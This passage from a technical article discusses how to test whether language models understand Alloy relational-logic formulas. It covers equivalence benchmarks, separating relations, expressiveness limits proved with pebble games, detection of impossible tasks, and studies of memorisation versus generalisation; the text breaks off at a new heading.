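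Twenty formulas make 190 pairs. In 105 of these, both formulas are correct and therefore equivalent. Another 75 combine a correct formula with a wrong one, which gives near misses that the model itself produced. The tester gets the right answers from the Analyzer, but the model must answer without it. The tester can also compare the model's verdicts with each other. If the model labels A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A not equivalent to C, at least one verdict is wrong.

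### Antisymmetry and asymmetry

Students often confuse these two properties:

```
Antisymmetric:  all x, y: S | x->y in r and y->x in r implies x = y
Asymmetric:     all x, y: S | x->y in r implies y->x not in r
```

Asymmetry and antisymmetry both rule out arrows in both directions between two different objects. Antisymmetry allows an object to point to itself, but asymmetry does not, because x and y can be the same object. The smallest relation that separates them therefore has one object, A, and one arrow, from A to itself, since both formulas are true when there are no arrows.

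With the two formulas stored as predicates, the tester can check this example in Alloy:

```
run Separates {
  Antisymmetric and not Asymmetric
  some a: S | S = a and r = a->a
} for 1
```

The Analyzer finds an instance, so the formulas differ.

If half of the pairs are equivalent, a model that guesses will get half of the yes-or-no questions right on average. A separating relation, which satisfies one formula but not the other, is usually harder to guess, but how much harder depends on the pair. Of the 512 relations on three objects, 189 are antisymmetric but not asymmetric, so a relation picked at random separates those two properties 37% of the time. A model could also recall a separating example, because textbooks explain the difference using an object that is related to itself.

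A much better question uses the faulty definition of an acyclic graph that rules out only cycles of up to three steps. Of the 65,536 relations on four objects, only 6 satisfy this definition but not the correct one. These are the rings through all four objects, and there are no others because adding any arrow to a ring creates a shorter cycle. A random guess would succeed about once in 11,000 attempts. The tester can calculate this chance in advance and choose pairs for which it is small.

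No relation separates two equivalent formulas, so a correct answer is just a yes, which is still weak evidence of understanding. The test still needs equivalent pairs, because without them a model could do well by assuming that any two formulas differ.

Allamanis and Yin (2025), in *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, use the same idea to compare Python programs. A language model reads two programs and suggests inputs, and a computer runs both programs on them. If the outputs differ, the programs are not equivalent, even if the model is unreliable. The method found differences from the reference solution in 24% of the programs that had passed a benchmark's own tests, or about 19% after allowing for false alarms.

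Many false alarms arise because a task doesn't specify which inputs matter. In one case, two programs meant to ignore capitalisation disagreed about the Greek string "ΣΣ", because Greek has two lower-case forms of sigma. This is less of a problem in Alloy, where the declarations determine which situations count.

### EquiBench: judging pairs of programs

*EquiBench* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on whether the two programs in a pair are equivalent. It used 2,400 pairs of six kinds, with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs of each kind. The table gives the percentage of correct answers and includes the two models from the Alloy experiment. Guessing would give 50%.

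| How the two programs differ | Average of 19 models | Best model | o3-mini | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C: one lacks some statements, which may or may not matter | 49.0 | 76.2 | 68.8 | 52.2 |
| CUDA (code for graphics chips): reorganised loops and memory use | 53.4 | 63.8 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Assembly code: rewritten by an optimiser | 66.7 | 84.5 | 84.5 | 78.2 |
| Python: different algorithms | 68.6 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 79.8 |
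| Python: renamed variables | 78.1 | 96.5 | 88.2 | 91.5 |
| Python: different algorithms and renamed variables | 68.5 | 88.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |

To find out whether the models relied on appearance, Cao and colleagues measured the similarity of each pair of programs with plagiarism-detection software. The models judged equivalent programs correctly more often when they looked alike, and inequivalent programs more often when they looked different. On the CUDA pairs, o3-mini recognised 27.5% of the equivalent pairs but 90.5% of the inequivalent ones, and GPT-4o recognised none of the equivalent pairs.

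In Alloy, a model with the same habit would wrongly reject `no iden & r` as equivalent to the two-variable formula for irreflexivity, because they look so different. It would also wrongly accept `some x: S | x->x not in r` as equivalent to the formula with `all`.

The CUDA results probably exaggerate the difficulty of judging Alloy formulas, because the CUDA programs average 437 lines. However, the inequivalent pairs come from unrelated programs, so even a model that barely followed the code could tell many of them apart. Length also doesn't explain every mistake. o3-mini correctly judged two short matrix programs to be equivalent, but gave the same verdict after the researchers removed a command that synchronises parallel threads. When they hinted that such commands were missing, it found the bug and explained it.

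A model that has only learned to classify pairs can also give a yes-or-no verdict. In *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection*, Shu, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared how well 13 language models judge whether a small change to a program affects its behaviour. Small code models with additional training on labelled pairs did best, ahead of models that relied on prompts alone. Such a classifier outputs only a label, so it could not supply an input on which the two programs behave differently.

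### CETBench: right verdicts for the wrong reason

Oza, Govil and colleagues (2025) deliberately created near misses in *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations*. Their benchmark, CETBench, applies one to five small edits to pairs of Python programs from programming contests. Each type of edit has a version that preserves the program's behaviour and one that breaks it. For example, reversing an "if" condition and swapping its two branches preserves the behaviour, but reversing the condition alone breaks it. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts after the edits.

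| Starting pair | Effect of the edits | GPT-4o | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of one program | Behaviour preserved | 97.0 | 98.5 | 90.5 |
| Two copies of one program | Behaviour broken | 81.0 | 90.5 | 93.0 |
| Two different correct solutions | Behaviour preserved | 71.8 | 70.7 | 54.8 |
| Two different correct solutions | Behaviour broken | 77.4 | 78.4 | 92.6 |

Small open models did far worse at detecting that one of two identical programs had been broken. Mistral-7B detected the change 0.2% of the time and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B 30.5%.

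GPT-5.1 was good at spotting broken programs, but it wrongly judged 49.6% of the equivalent pairs with different algorithms to be different. Its 92.6% on the same pairs after they were edited to break the equivalence is therefore less impressive than it looks. Many of those verdicts may have been right only because the edits made the programs differ, as GPT-5.1 had already wrongly believed they did. Oza and colleagues found this fault by reading the models' explanations, in which the models often cited the difference in algorithm and overlooked the edit. The models could not have earned credit this way if they had been required to give an input on which the two programs behave differently.

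GPT-5.1 may also have applied a stricter standard than the benchmark. Oza and colleagues did not give it the contest's task description, which specifies the allowed inputs. Two correct solutions can behave differently on inputs the contest would never use, such as an empty list, so a careful reader could fairly call them inequivalent.

### Different answers to equivalent questions

Different answers to two versions of the same question can also show that a model doesn't recognise an equivalence. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, tested OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-Next-80B by giving them facts and rules in English and asking whether a statement followed. They then rewrote the rules using De Morgan's laws, double negation and material implication, which turns "if P then Q" into "not P or Q".

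Between 21.1% and 37.5% of the models' answers changed when the rewritten version mixed these rules. This was about 20 percentage points more than when a model answered the original question twice. Including the rewrite rules in the prompt made little difference. Gemini's accuracy on the mixed version rose from 67.7% to 70.4%, and Qwen's fell from 66.9% to 66.1%. A model can therefore be given the rules and still fail to use them to recognise that two questions are equivalent.

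The rewritten questions may be harder, as with other reworded tasks. Liu and colleagues argue against this by comparing rewritten versions with one another. Qwen's answers differed between the mixed version and the version with only material implication in 19.2% of cases, whereas repeating a question changed 2.6% of its answers. For o3, 12.5% of answers went from right to wrong between these two versions and 10.8% from wrong to right, so neither version was much harder than the other. However, the researchers measured the effect of repetition using the original questions, which were easier for the models. If a model is uncertain about both rewritten versions, its answers may vary a lot even when the wording stays the same. Repeating the rewritten questions would show how much of the 19.2% comes from such variation.

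None of these three studies tested a flagship model from 2026. The newest model in EquiBench is o4-mini, from April 2025, and the newest in CETBench is GPT-5.1, from November 2025. The study by Liu and colleagues is from 2026 but used models from 2025. The scores in these studies are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture, for instance, relies on a counterexample. A separating relation is also a counterexample, but one that is far easier to find.

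### GPT-5's examples for Alloy requirements

The most direct evidence on whether a model understands what Alloy formulas mean comes from the test cases that GPT-5 wrote for Cunha and Macedo. Each case lists every object and arrow in a situation, so rewriting formulas helps little in producing one. A positive case should satisfy the requirement and a negative case should violate it. Cunha and Macedo used these cases to look for mistakes in formulas that students had submitted to Alloy4Fun. A formula that rejects a valid positive case is too strict, and one that accepts a valid negative case is too loose.

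For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", one wrong formula is `all p: Person | p in Student implies some p.enrolled`, which requires every student to be enrolled in something. GPT-5's negative case has a professor who is not a student but is enrolled in two courses. The formula wrongly accepts this case, which exposes the mistake. The most common wrong formula that students wrote, `all p: Professor | no p.enrolled`, passes both test cases that Cunha and Macedo print. A positive case in which an enrolled person is both a professor and a student would expose it, as would a negative case in which an enrolled person is neither.

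Cunha and Macedo asked for between one and five cases of each kind and ran them against thousands of wrong formulas, all with different meanings:

| Positive and negative cases per requirement | Wrong formulas | Undetected | Average share undetected per requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of each | 5,587 | 2,204 | 38.1% |
| 2 of each | 4,623 | 814 | 17.0% |
| 3 of each | 4,395 | 525 | 9.9% |
| 5 of each | 4,816 | 348 | 6.4% |

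With five of each kind, GPT-5's test cases caught 93% of the wrong formulas, although the prompt included none of those formulas. GPT-5 is unlikely to have recalled the test cases from training, because although the students' formulas are public, Cunha and Macedo know of no published test cases for these exercises.

The figures exclude requirements for which any of GPT-5's cases were invalid (8 of the 43 when it wrote five of each), so they describe the requirements it handled best. Some wrong formulas are also so far off that almost any example would expose them, and a comparison with random examples would show how many. Even with five of each, GPT-5 caught every wrong formula for only five requirements. An exhaustive search showed that two of each would be enough for most requirements, but nobody could be expected to find those cases without seeing the wrong formulas first.

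Over three runs with three cases of each kind, 30 of GPT-5's cases were invalid. Eleven had syntax errors, five broke an earlier requirement, and 14 disagreed with the reference solution. Nine of those 14 were for "A professor cannot teach colleagues". GPT-5, like many students, took "colleagues" to mean all other professors, but the intended meaning was professors who teach a course together.

This is good evidence that GPT-5 could connect requirements with the situations that satisfy them. But the requirements were in English, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 can read a formula. Researchers could test that with a small change to the experiment, by giving the model only a formula and asking for one relation that satisfies it and one that does not.

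### Potemkin understanding

In a few cases, GPT-5 wrote valid test cases for one requirement, then broke that requirement while writing a test case for a later one. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that inconsistencies like this are common and undermine the usual way of testing models. The title refers to Potemkin villages, which were supposedly façades with nothing behind them.

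Mancoridis and colleagues define an interpretation of a concept as a function that labels every possible example valid or invalid. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every mistaken interpretation a person might have. They call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the whole keystone correctly but still labels some other example wrongly. On this view, fifteen correct formulas might show that a student understands irreflexivity without showing that a model does, because a model might fail in ways that no student would.

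Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using a correct definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The potemkin rate is the share of further questions that a model gets wrong about concepts it has defined correctly. It was 0.40 for both producing and editing examples. For classifying examples, the models got about 28% wrong, but the reported rate was 0.55 because the researchers doubled it so that guessing would score 1.

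*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorise definitions that they cannot apply. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test any people, so their assumption that a correct definition is a keystone for humans remains unproven. The post also criticises the doubling as a way of making the numbers look bigger. (It then halves all three rates, although the researchers doubled only the one for classification.)

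The definition of potemkin understanding is also all or nothing. A single careless slip is enough to meet it, so almost everybody would have potemkin understanding of almost everything. The error rates are more informative than the label, and 28–40% is too high to be explained by careless slips. But these rates come from old models, and whether a story illustrates a psychological bias is partly a matter of opinion. A similar test in Alloy would avoid the second problem, because the Analyzer could settle every case.

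Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own examples. According to the LessWrong post, which again removes the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, but o3-mini and R1 only 2%. If this carries over to logic, the two models from the Alloy experiment would rarely disagree with their own formulas. They could still be wrong, since a model that misunderstands a property can repeat the mistake when it judges its answer.

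### When writing and judging come apart

If a model writes correct formulas but can't tell them from near misses, it may have produced them by recall or rewriting. Judging can also be harder than writing, because the tester chooses the formulas and the model can't keep to forms it finds easy. Taking the pairs from the model's own list reduces this problem. A model that judges well but writes poorly would seem to know the logic but not the notation. This could be true of o3-mini, since about a quarter of the formulas it wrote from English had syntax errors.

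A model that lists equivalent formulas and judges pairs well may still only be rewriting. It can write the list by applying rules to one stored formula, then judge a pair by checking whether the same rules connect the two. Wu and Sullivan's program works this way and never accepted a wrong student answer, though it has no information about which graphs satisfy a property. The method would work especially well on R1's list for an acyclic graph, where a few rewrites connect most of the formulas.

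Separating relations are harder to explain like this, because a rule that preserves meaning can't produce one. A model would also need rules for drawing conclusions. For antisymmetry and asymmetry, it could reason as follows:

```
r & ~r in iden     -- r is antisymmetric
some r & ~r        -- r is not asymmetric
some r & iden      -- so some object points to itself
```

The last line describes the relation we need. Recognising it is still symbol manipulation, and the Analyzer also finds its counterexamples by solving constraints. But a model that could recognise it for any short formula could work out which arrangements of arrows make the formula true, and it would be hard to say what understanding of the formula the model still lacked.

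A quicker method is to test the formulas on a short list of standard relations, such as an object that points to itself, two objects that point to each other, and an empty set. This distinguishes many textbook formulas that are almost equivalent. It would miss the difference between the two definitions of an acyclic graph, which agree on every relation with fewer than four objects.

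## Can the model write a formula in a required form, and say when none exists?

When Hong and colleagues asked for twenty formulas, the models could keep to the forms they produced most easily. A tester can instead require a particular form, such as a formula with exactly one variable or one without the closure operator `^`. For some combinations of property and form, logicians have proved that no formula exists, and the right answer is to say so. This is hard for a model that only rewrites formulas, because failing to reach the required form could mean either that the form is impossible or that the model's rules are incomplete.

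### Filling in the blanks

The 2025 experiment included a simple test of this kind. Hong and colleagues gave the models sketches, which are formulas with blanks, and listed what could go in each blank. Their introductory example is a sketch of irreflexivity:

`all s, t: S | s->t in r implies [expression] [operator] [expression]`

Each expression blank has nine options, such as `s`, `t->t` and `s.r`. The operator can be `in`, `=`, `!in` or `!=`. ChatGPT chose `s != t`, which gives the reference formula.

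In the main experiment, o3-mini and R1 each completed ten of the eleven sketches on the first attempt. o3-mini's answer for Circular and R1's for Function had syntax errors. Each model succeeded on its second attempt, after the researchers told it about the error.

The table shows how many completions some of the sketches allow, and how many of these are equivalent to the reference formula:

| Sketch | Possible completions | Correct completions |
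|---|---|---|
| Irreflexive (introductory example) | 9 × 4 × 9 = 324 | 33 |
| Irreflexive (main experiment) | 7 × 4 × 7 = 196 | 30 |
| Acyclic | 6 × 4 × 6 = 144 | 4 |
| Reflexive | 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 | 1 |
| Function | 5 × 3 = 15 | 1 |

Of the 22 first attempts, 20 were correct, which is too many to explain by luck. But most of the sketches are the reference formula with its end missing, so a model that had memorised the textbook definition could complete them.

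For reflexivity, o3-mini completed the sketch, although only one of the twenty formulas it wrote from the English description was correct. The sketch starts with `all s: S` and does not offer `iden`, which rules out the mistaken answer `iden in r`. This fits the guess that o3-mini had trouble with `iden` and not with reflexivity itself, but one sketch with 36 completions is little evidence.

A harder sketch would leave out the textbook answer. If the only expressions on offer for irreflexivity were `s.r` and `t.r`, there would be 16 completions, three of them correct. One is:

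`all s, t: S | s->t in r implies s.r !in t.r`

This means that if s points to t, then s points to something that t does not point to. In an irreflexive relation, t itself is such an object. If some object does point to itself, the formula is false, because s and t can both be that object and then they point to the same things. A model is much less likely to have memorised this version.

### How many variables does a property need?

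Suppose the tester allows only quantifiers, the usual connectives, and conditions of the form `x->y in r` and `x = y`. Irreflexivity then needs one variable, as in `all x: S | x->x not in r`, while transitivity needs three. *On the satisfiability problem for fragments of two-variable logic* (2018) lists transitivity and being an equivalence relation among the properties that no two-variable formula can express.

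The limit holds even if the formula uses a name more than once. With two names, we can still describe a path of any fixed length. For example, this formula is true when a path of three steps starts at x:

`some y: S | x->y in r and (some x: S | y->x in r and (some y: S | x->y in r))`

But after the second `some`, x stands for a different object, so the formula can no longer refer to the start of the path. Transitivity requires comparing the start of a path with its end, while the object in the middle connects them.

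Logicians prove such limits with a game. In the version in *Ehrenfeucht-Fraïssé Games*, a textbook chapter, Samson and Delilah play on two relations with, in this case, two pairs of pebbles. Each pair stands for a variable name. On each turn, Samson places or moves a pebble onto an object in either relation, and Delilah puts its partner on an object in the other relation. Delilah loses if the pebbled objects in one relation are connected differently from those in the other. If she can avoid losing forever, however Samson plays, no formula with two variable names is true of one relation and false of the other.

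We therefore need a transitive relation and a non-transitive one that allow Delilah to keep going. In this pair, every object also points to itself:

```
Transitive:      A <-> B     C <-> D
Not transitive:  A <-> B <-> C <-> D <-> A
```

In the second relation, you can get from A to C in two steps, but no arrow goes directly from A to C. In both relations, every object is connected in both directions to at least one other object and unconnected to at least one other. Because Samson can compare only two objects at a time, this is enough for Delilah to match any move. With a third pair of pebbles, Samson would win by choosing A, B and C in the second relation.

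In Alloy, the tester also has to ban joins. Otherwise `r.r in r` meets the limit, since it has no visible variables and the join hides a "there exists". Uezato and Nakamura (2026), in *An Exponential Succinctness Gap between Three-Variable Logic and the Calculus of Relations*, describe the result that formulas with no variables, built from joins, reversal, union, intersection and complement, can express the same things as first-order formulas with three variables. This result goes back to Alfred Tarski's work in the 1940s.

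The tester can therefore also ask for a variable-free version of the statement that four different objects all point to one another. None exists with these operators, because the statement needs four variables. In other cases a variable-free version exists but is too long to write. Uezato and Nakamura prove this with a family of three-variable formulas whose length grows in proportion to a number *k*. Any variable-free version needs at least 2<sup>*k*−1</sup> joins, which is 512 when *k* is 10. A fair test would ask only for forms in which the answer is reasonably short or doesn't exist.

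### Acyclicity and the limits of bounded checking

No first-order formula can express acyclicity, however many variables it uses. A formula with a fixed number of nested quantifiers can only describe each object's surroundings up to a certain distance. Every object in the middle of a long chain has one arrow coming in and one going out, as does every object on a large ring.

The textbook chapter proves this by comparing a chain with a shorter chain and a separate ring. For formulas with quantifiers nested two deep, it is enough to compare a chain of 32 objects with a chain of 16 beside a ring of 16. Both graphs contain the same number of objects with each kind of surroundings, so no such formula can distinguish them, although only the second has a cycle. Deeper nesting lets a formula describe larger surroundings, but the same argument works with longer chains and a longer ring.

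If a tester asks for acyclicity without closure, a model may still give an answer that passes the Analyzer's check. For example, the formula that rules out only cycles of up to three steps passes at scope 3 but fails at scope 4. Hong and colleagues use the default scope of 3 in the examples that explain their method, so this formula would have passed there. All eleven formulas they print for R1 use `^link`, so none relied on this loophole.

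Raising the scope catches this formula but not every formula of its kind. A model can double the length of the forbidden cycles with each new definition:

```
let r2 = r + r.r | let r4 = r2 + r2.r2 | let r8 = r4 + r4.r4 | no iden & r8
```

Here `r2` contains the pairs connected by one or two steps, `r4` those connected by up to four, and `r8` up to eight. The smallest counterexample is a ring of nine objects. With ten such definitions, the smallest would be a ring of 1,025, far larger than the Analyzer could realistically search for. The tester should therefore rely on the theorem and mark every closure-free first-order answer wrong, even if the Analyzer finds no counterexample.

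Language models do write formulas that fit only the cases they are given. *INDUCTION* (Batzoglou, 2026) gave models several small relational structures with some objects labelled and asked for one first-order formula that picked out the labelled objects in all of them. On a version with some facts hidden, 93.5% of GPT-5.4's formulas were valid, but only 64.0% were both valid and at most 25 nodes larger than the formula that defined the labels. On new structures, short formulas worked far better than long ones, which often split the given structures into cases. A length limit would discourage such answers, but not the doubling trick, whose answers stay short.

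### A correct formula that the Analyzer rejects

A different idea expresses acyclicity without closure and is correct for finite graphs of every size:

`no s: set Node | some s and all n: s | some n.link & s`

It means there is no non-empty set of nodes in which every node has a successor inside the set. If the graph has a cycle, the nodes on the cycle form such a set. Conversely, if such a set exists, we can start at any node in it and keep following arrows without leaving it. Because the set is finite, we eventually return to a node already visited, which completes a cycle. The argument fails in an infinite graph, because a chain that never ends has no cycle, but its nodes form such a set.

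The formula doesn't contradict the theorem, because it quantifies over sets of nodes, whereas first-order logic quantifies only over single objects. Alloy's grammar allows quantification over sets, but the standard Analyzer often can't handle it. Milicevic, Near and colleagues explain in *Alloy* that the Analyzer then stops with an error about "higher-order quantification that could not be skolemized".

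Skolemization replaces a claim that something exists with a name for that thing, as Alloy's *Skolemization Relations* describes. The solver then looks for a value for the name. This works for "there is a set", but for "every set" the Alloy Analyzer would have to go through all the subsets. In teaching notes from Brown University, a command with `some cities: set City` runs, but changing `some` to `all` produces an error.

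This affects how a tester can compare the set-based formula with the usual one. Suppose `SetForm` and `Closure` are predicates that contain the two definitions:

```
check { Closure iff SetForm }      -- error
check { Closure implies SetForm }  -- runs
check { SetForm implies Closure }  -- error
```

A counterexample to the second claim would be an acyclic graph with a set that breaks `SetForm`, so the Analyzer only has to find one set. For the third, it would have to show that no set breaks `SetForm`. The tester can get around this by naming the set:

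```
check { not Closure implies
  (let s = {n: Node | n in n.^link} |
    some s and all n: s | some n.link & s) }
```

This formula checks that all the nodes on cycles together form a set of the required kind. It has no quantifier over sets, so the Analyzer can run it. Milicevic and colleagues also built an extended Analyzer, `Alloy*`, that accepts the original comparison. `Alloy*` finds a candidate solution, searches for a set that refutes it, and uses that set to guide the next search.

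The set-based formula is valid Alloy and shows a good grasp of what acyclicity means, but if a model had given it in the 2025 experiment, the researchers would probably have recorded a syntax error.

### Do models say when a task is impossible?

Several studies have tested whether models identify mathematical problems that have no solution. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) tested six open models on 313 solvable problems and 1,102 unsolvable versions of them, which either lack necessary information or contain contradictory information. With an ordinary prompt, most of the models rarely identified the unsolvable ones. Two Qwen3 models did best, at about 25%. All six identified them much more often when the prompt mentioned that they could call a problem unsolvable. But two models with additional training in French or Greek then also called many more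 solvable problems in that language unsolvable.

A model can fail to say that a problem is unsolvable even when its internal activity contains information about whether it is. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether a problem was solvable. On the unsolvable problems in English, Gemma 4's written verdict agreed with the classifier 27% of the time under the ordinary prompt and 76% under the other prompt. Because the classifier learned from the correct labels, its predictions show that the activity contained relevant information, not that Gemma used it.

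Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning the Boundary of Solvability* that current models often confuse impossible tasks with tasks that are beyond their ability, and give confident answers to questions that contain a contradiction. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), some models made the opposite mistake when they had to prove a true theorem, calling it false and giving a counterexample that did not work.

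None of these studies includes a request for a formula in a form that can't express the property, and no other published experiment seems to either. Such a test is therefore only a proposal, but existing work suggests how to design it. Half the requests should be possible, because otherwise a model could score well by always refusing. Every prompt should mention that there may be no answer, so that the wording doesn't reveal which requests are impossible. Impossible requests should also look like possible ones, just as Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, deliberately built unsatisfiable formulas of a kind that is usually satisfiable.

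The model should also give a reason for a refusal. For transitivity with two names, a good reason would be a pair of relations like the two on four objects, with an explanation of how Delilah can match every move. For acyclicity, one pair is not enough, and the model would have to explain how to build longer chains and rings for deeper formulas.

### New requests with known answers

A correct refusal on a famous example is no better evidence of understanding than a correct formula for a famous property, because these theorems are published and textbooks print their proofs. A model could recall that transitivity needs three variables, just as it could recall `r.r in r`.

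The tester can avoid this by generating new relations and asking for a formula that separates them. For example, the task might be to write a formula with at most two variable names that is true of the first graph and false of the second, or to say that none exists. All arrows run one way around the rings:

| Request | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two rings of two | One ring of four |
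| 2 | Two rings of three | One ring of six |

The first request is possible, because `some x, y: S | x->y in r and y->x in r` is true only of the rings of two. The second is impossible, because in both of its graphs every object has one successor and a different predecessor, and is unconnected to at least one other object, so Delilah can always reply. The requests look almost the same, and a model can't tell them apart by recognising a well-known property.

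A program can play the game on any two small graphs, so it can produce as many requests as the tester needs. The scope no longer matters, because the Analyzer only has to evaluate the model's formula on two fixed graphs.

The tester can also limit the number of quantifiers instead of the number of names. *On the Number of Quantifiers as a Complexity Measure* (2022) gives the example of a graph in which some node has both an incoming and an outgoing arrow:

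`some x: S | (some y: S | x->y in r) and (some y: S | y->x in r)`

This formula has two variable names but three quantifiers, and no formula with only two quantifiers would work. A related game can be used to determine how many quantifiers are needed. The players work with two sets of graphs, and one player, Delilah, can copy a graph to try several replies at once. According to a theorem in *Who Wins the Multi-Structural Game?* (2025), her opponent can win in *m* rounds exactly when a formula with at most *m* quantifiers separates the two sets.

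A model might also have learned these games from a textbook, but it would still have to work out who wins on graphs it has not seen, which means reasoning about what a whole class of formulas can distinguish.

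## What do controlled training and a model's internals reveal?

Almost every test described so far leaves some doubt about what the model saw in training. Researchers can remove most of this doubt by training a model themselves. They can train one version with a particular formula and another without it. If only the first can write the formula, then including it in the training data made the difference.

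### Training with and without one item

Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this comparison into a measure. For a training item *x*,

mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*)

Performance here is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly from the preceding ones. Suppose four models train on a page of Alloy exercises and predict 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% of its tokens, while four others train without it and predict 50%, 55%, 55% and 60%. The page's score is the difference between the averages, 95% and 55%, which is 0.40. If the second group had averaged 93%, the score would be 0.02, because those models would have learned nearly everything on the page from other sources.

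Training new models for every document would take a great deal of computation, so Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models on each of three text collections, giving each model a random quarter of about 2.1 million documents. About 100 models had therefore seen any given document and 300 had not, which allowed the same 400 models to be used to score the whole collection. A news report in capital letters scored 0.65, while a stock-market notice that a website had published in many almost identical versions scored 0.04.

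The notice's low score shows why the measure is hard to apply to textbook formulas. Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). If a formula has nine near-duplicates in the collection, a model trained without the original still has a 92% chance of having at least one of them in its training data (1 − 0.75<sup>9</sup>). It can then recall the formula, so the score stays close to zero. To test recall of `no iden & r`, researchers would have to remove all its near-duplicates as well as the original, and probably its semantic duplicates, since training on those can also raise scores.

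*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposes a measure of memorisation that needs no retraining. The measure compares the probability of a phrase after its original opening words with its average probability after random openings. "John Doe" is a likely name in many sentences, so a model that writes it has not necessarily memorised a particular sentence. On 50 passages, the measure had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation. In the largest Llama and OPT models tested, 55–90% of the sequences that a standard test counts as memorised were merely common. The measure would not help much with Alloy, because `no iden & r` is likely only after a description of irreflexivity, whether the model recalls the formula or works it out.

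### Reproducing what code does

Meeus and colleagues made a similar comparison with larger models to measure functional memorisation, in which a model reproduces the behaviour of training code but not its text. They used four open models, StarCoder, CrystalCoder and two sizes of Olmo 3. They studied code from a late stage of training and compared versions of each model from before and after that stage.

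They chose functions of 10 to 50 lines in five programming languages and used a language model to select those with distinctive logic, such as business rules. Both versions received the function's first line and some of the code before it, but no description of what the function should do. A coding agent then ran the original and both answers on about ten inputs and compared their full behaviour, including error messages and changes to files.

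In one example, the original function contains fixed values for particular cities. The later version of Olmo 3 reproduced this logic in code with a different structure. Its code matched the original on 80% of the inputs, while the earlier version's code matched on none. The overlap in wording with the original was only 0.26. This is convincing evidence of memory, because programming skill alone could not have supplied the city values.

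| Model | Functions memorised in behaviour but not wording |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.0–3.4% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder and CrystalCoder | 0.3–0.5% |

The ranges cover different languages and data sources. The models had memorised 0.3–1.0% of functions almost word for word, by the same before-and-after comparison. A search for similar text would have missed 92% of the cases that running the code revealed in the larger Olmo model. The earlier version already matched the behaviour of up to 6.3% of the functions, so a test without it would have counted many of these natural solutions as memorised.

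The larger Olmo model reproduced the behaviour of some Python functions but not their wording. These functions had 83 semantic near-duplicates on average, compared with 14 for functions where it reproduced neither. Seeing the same logic written in many ways, as in Alloy4Fun's data, may therefore help a model learn the logic without memorising the wording.

The comparison is imperfect because the later version also trained on a lot of other code and may have improved at programming in general. Counting the functions that only the earlier version gets right would show how many differences arise by chance. Running the code is also slow, at two to five minutes per function. A language model used as a judge found 68% of the matches in one Python dataset and wrongly flagged 1% of the other functions. But only about 2% of the functions in that dataset were real matches, so roughly four in ten of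 its flags would be false.

For formulas, the Alloy Analyzer could replace the ten inputs, and a canonical form could replace the measure of wording. The prompt needs more care, because a model that has never seen the formula may still work it out from a description of irreflexivity. Researchers could instead add an invented property such as `~r.r in r.r` to the training data under a meaningless name like `Zindle`, and later ask only for the definition of `Zindle`. A model without this training could only guess. If the trained model wrote `all x: S | x.r->x.r in r.r`, it would have remembered the meaning but written it in a different form. Such functional memorisation is compatible with understanding the formula, although a model that stored the original and rewrote it could give the same answer.

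### Knights and knaves

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, A says "B is a knave" and B says "We are both knights". If A were a knave, B would be a knight making a false statement, so A is the knight and B the knave. If B instead says "At least one of us is a knave", A is the knave and B the knight.

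A program can generate such puzzles, change one statement and calculate the new answer. Xie and colleagues used this to define a memorisation score:

score = (puzzles solved − puzzles still solved after a change) / (all puzzles)

If a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles but only 45 of those 90 after they are changed, its score is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An unreliable model that solves any puzzle, seen or unseen, 70% of the time would also get a positive score, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A high score is therefore better evidence of memorisation if the model scores lower on puzzles it did not train on, as was generally the case here.

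Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size. The score reached about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. When the researchers swapped the roles so that knights always lied, the models got almost nothing right.

But the models also got better at new puzzles as they memorised more. Training on puzzles of one size usually improved results on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, up from almost none.

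Memorisation and generalisation can rise together. Suppose a model first solves 40 of 100 training puzzles, and still solves 8 of those 40 after they are changed. Later it solves 90, and still solves 36 of them after the change. Its memorisation score, which here is the share of all 100 puzzles that it solves only in their original form, has risen from 0.32 to 0.54, even though it now solves many more of the changed puzzles. A high memorisation score for Alloy formulas would therefore not show that a model had failed to learn the logic. The models tested are now old, so the result is better evidence about how training works than about what current models can do.

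### Training on formal proofs

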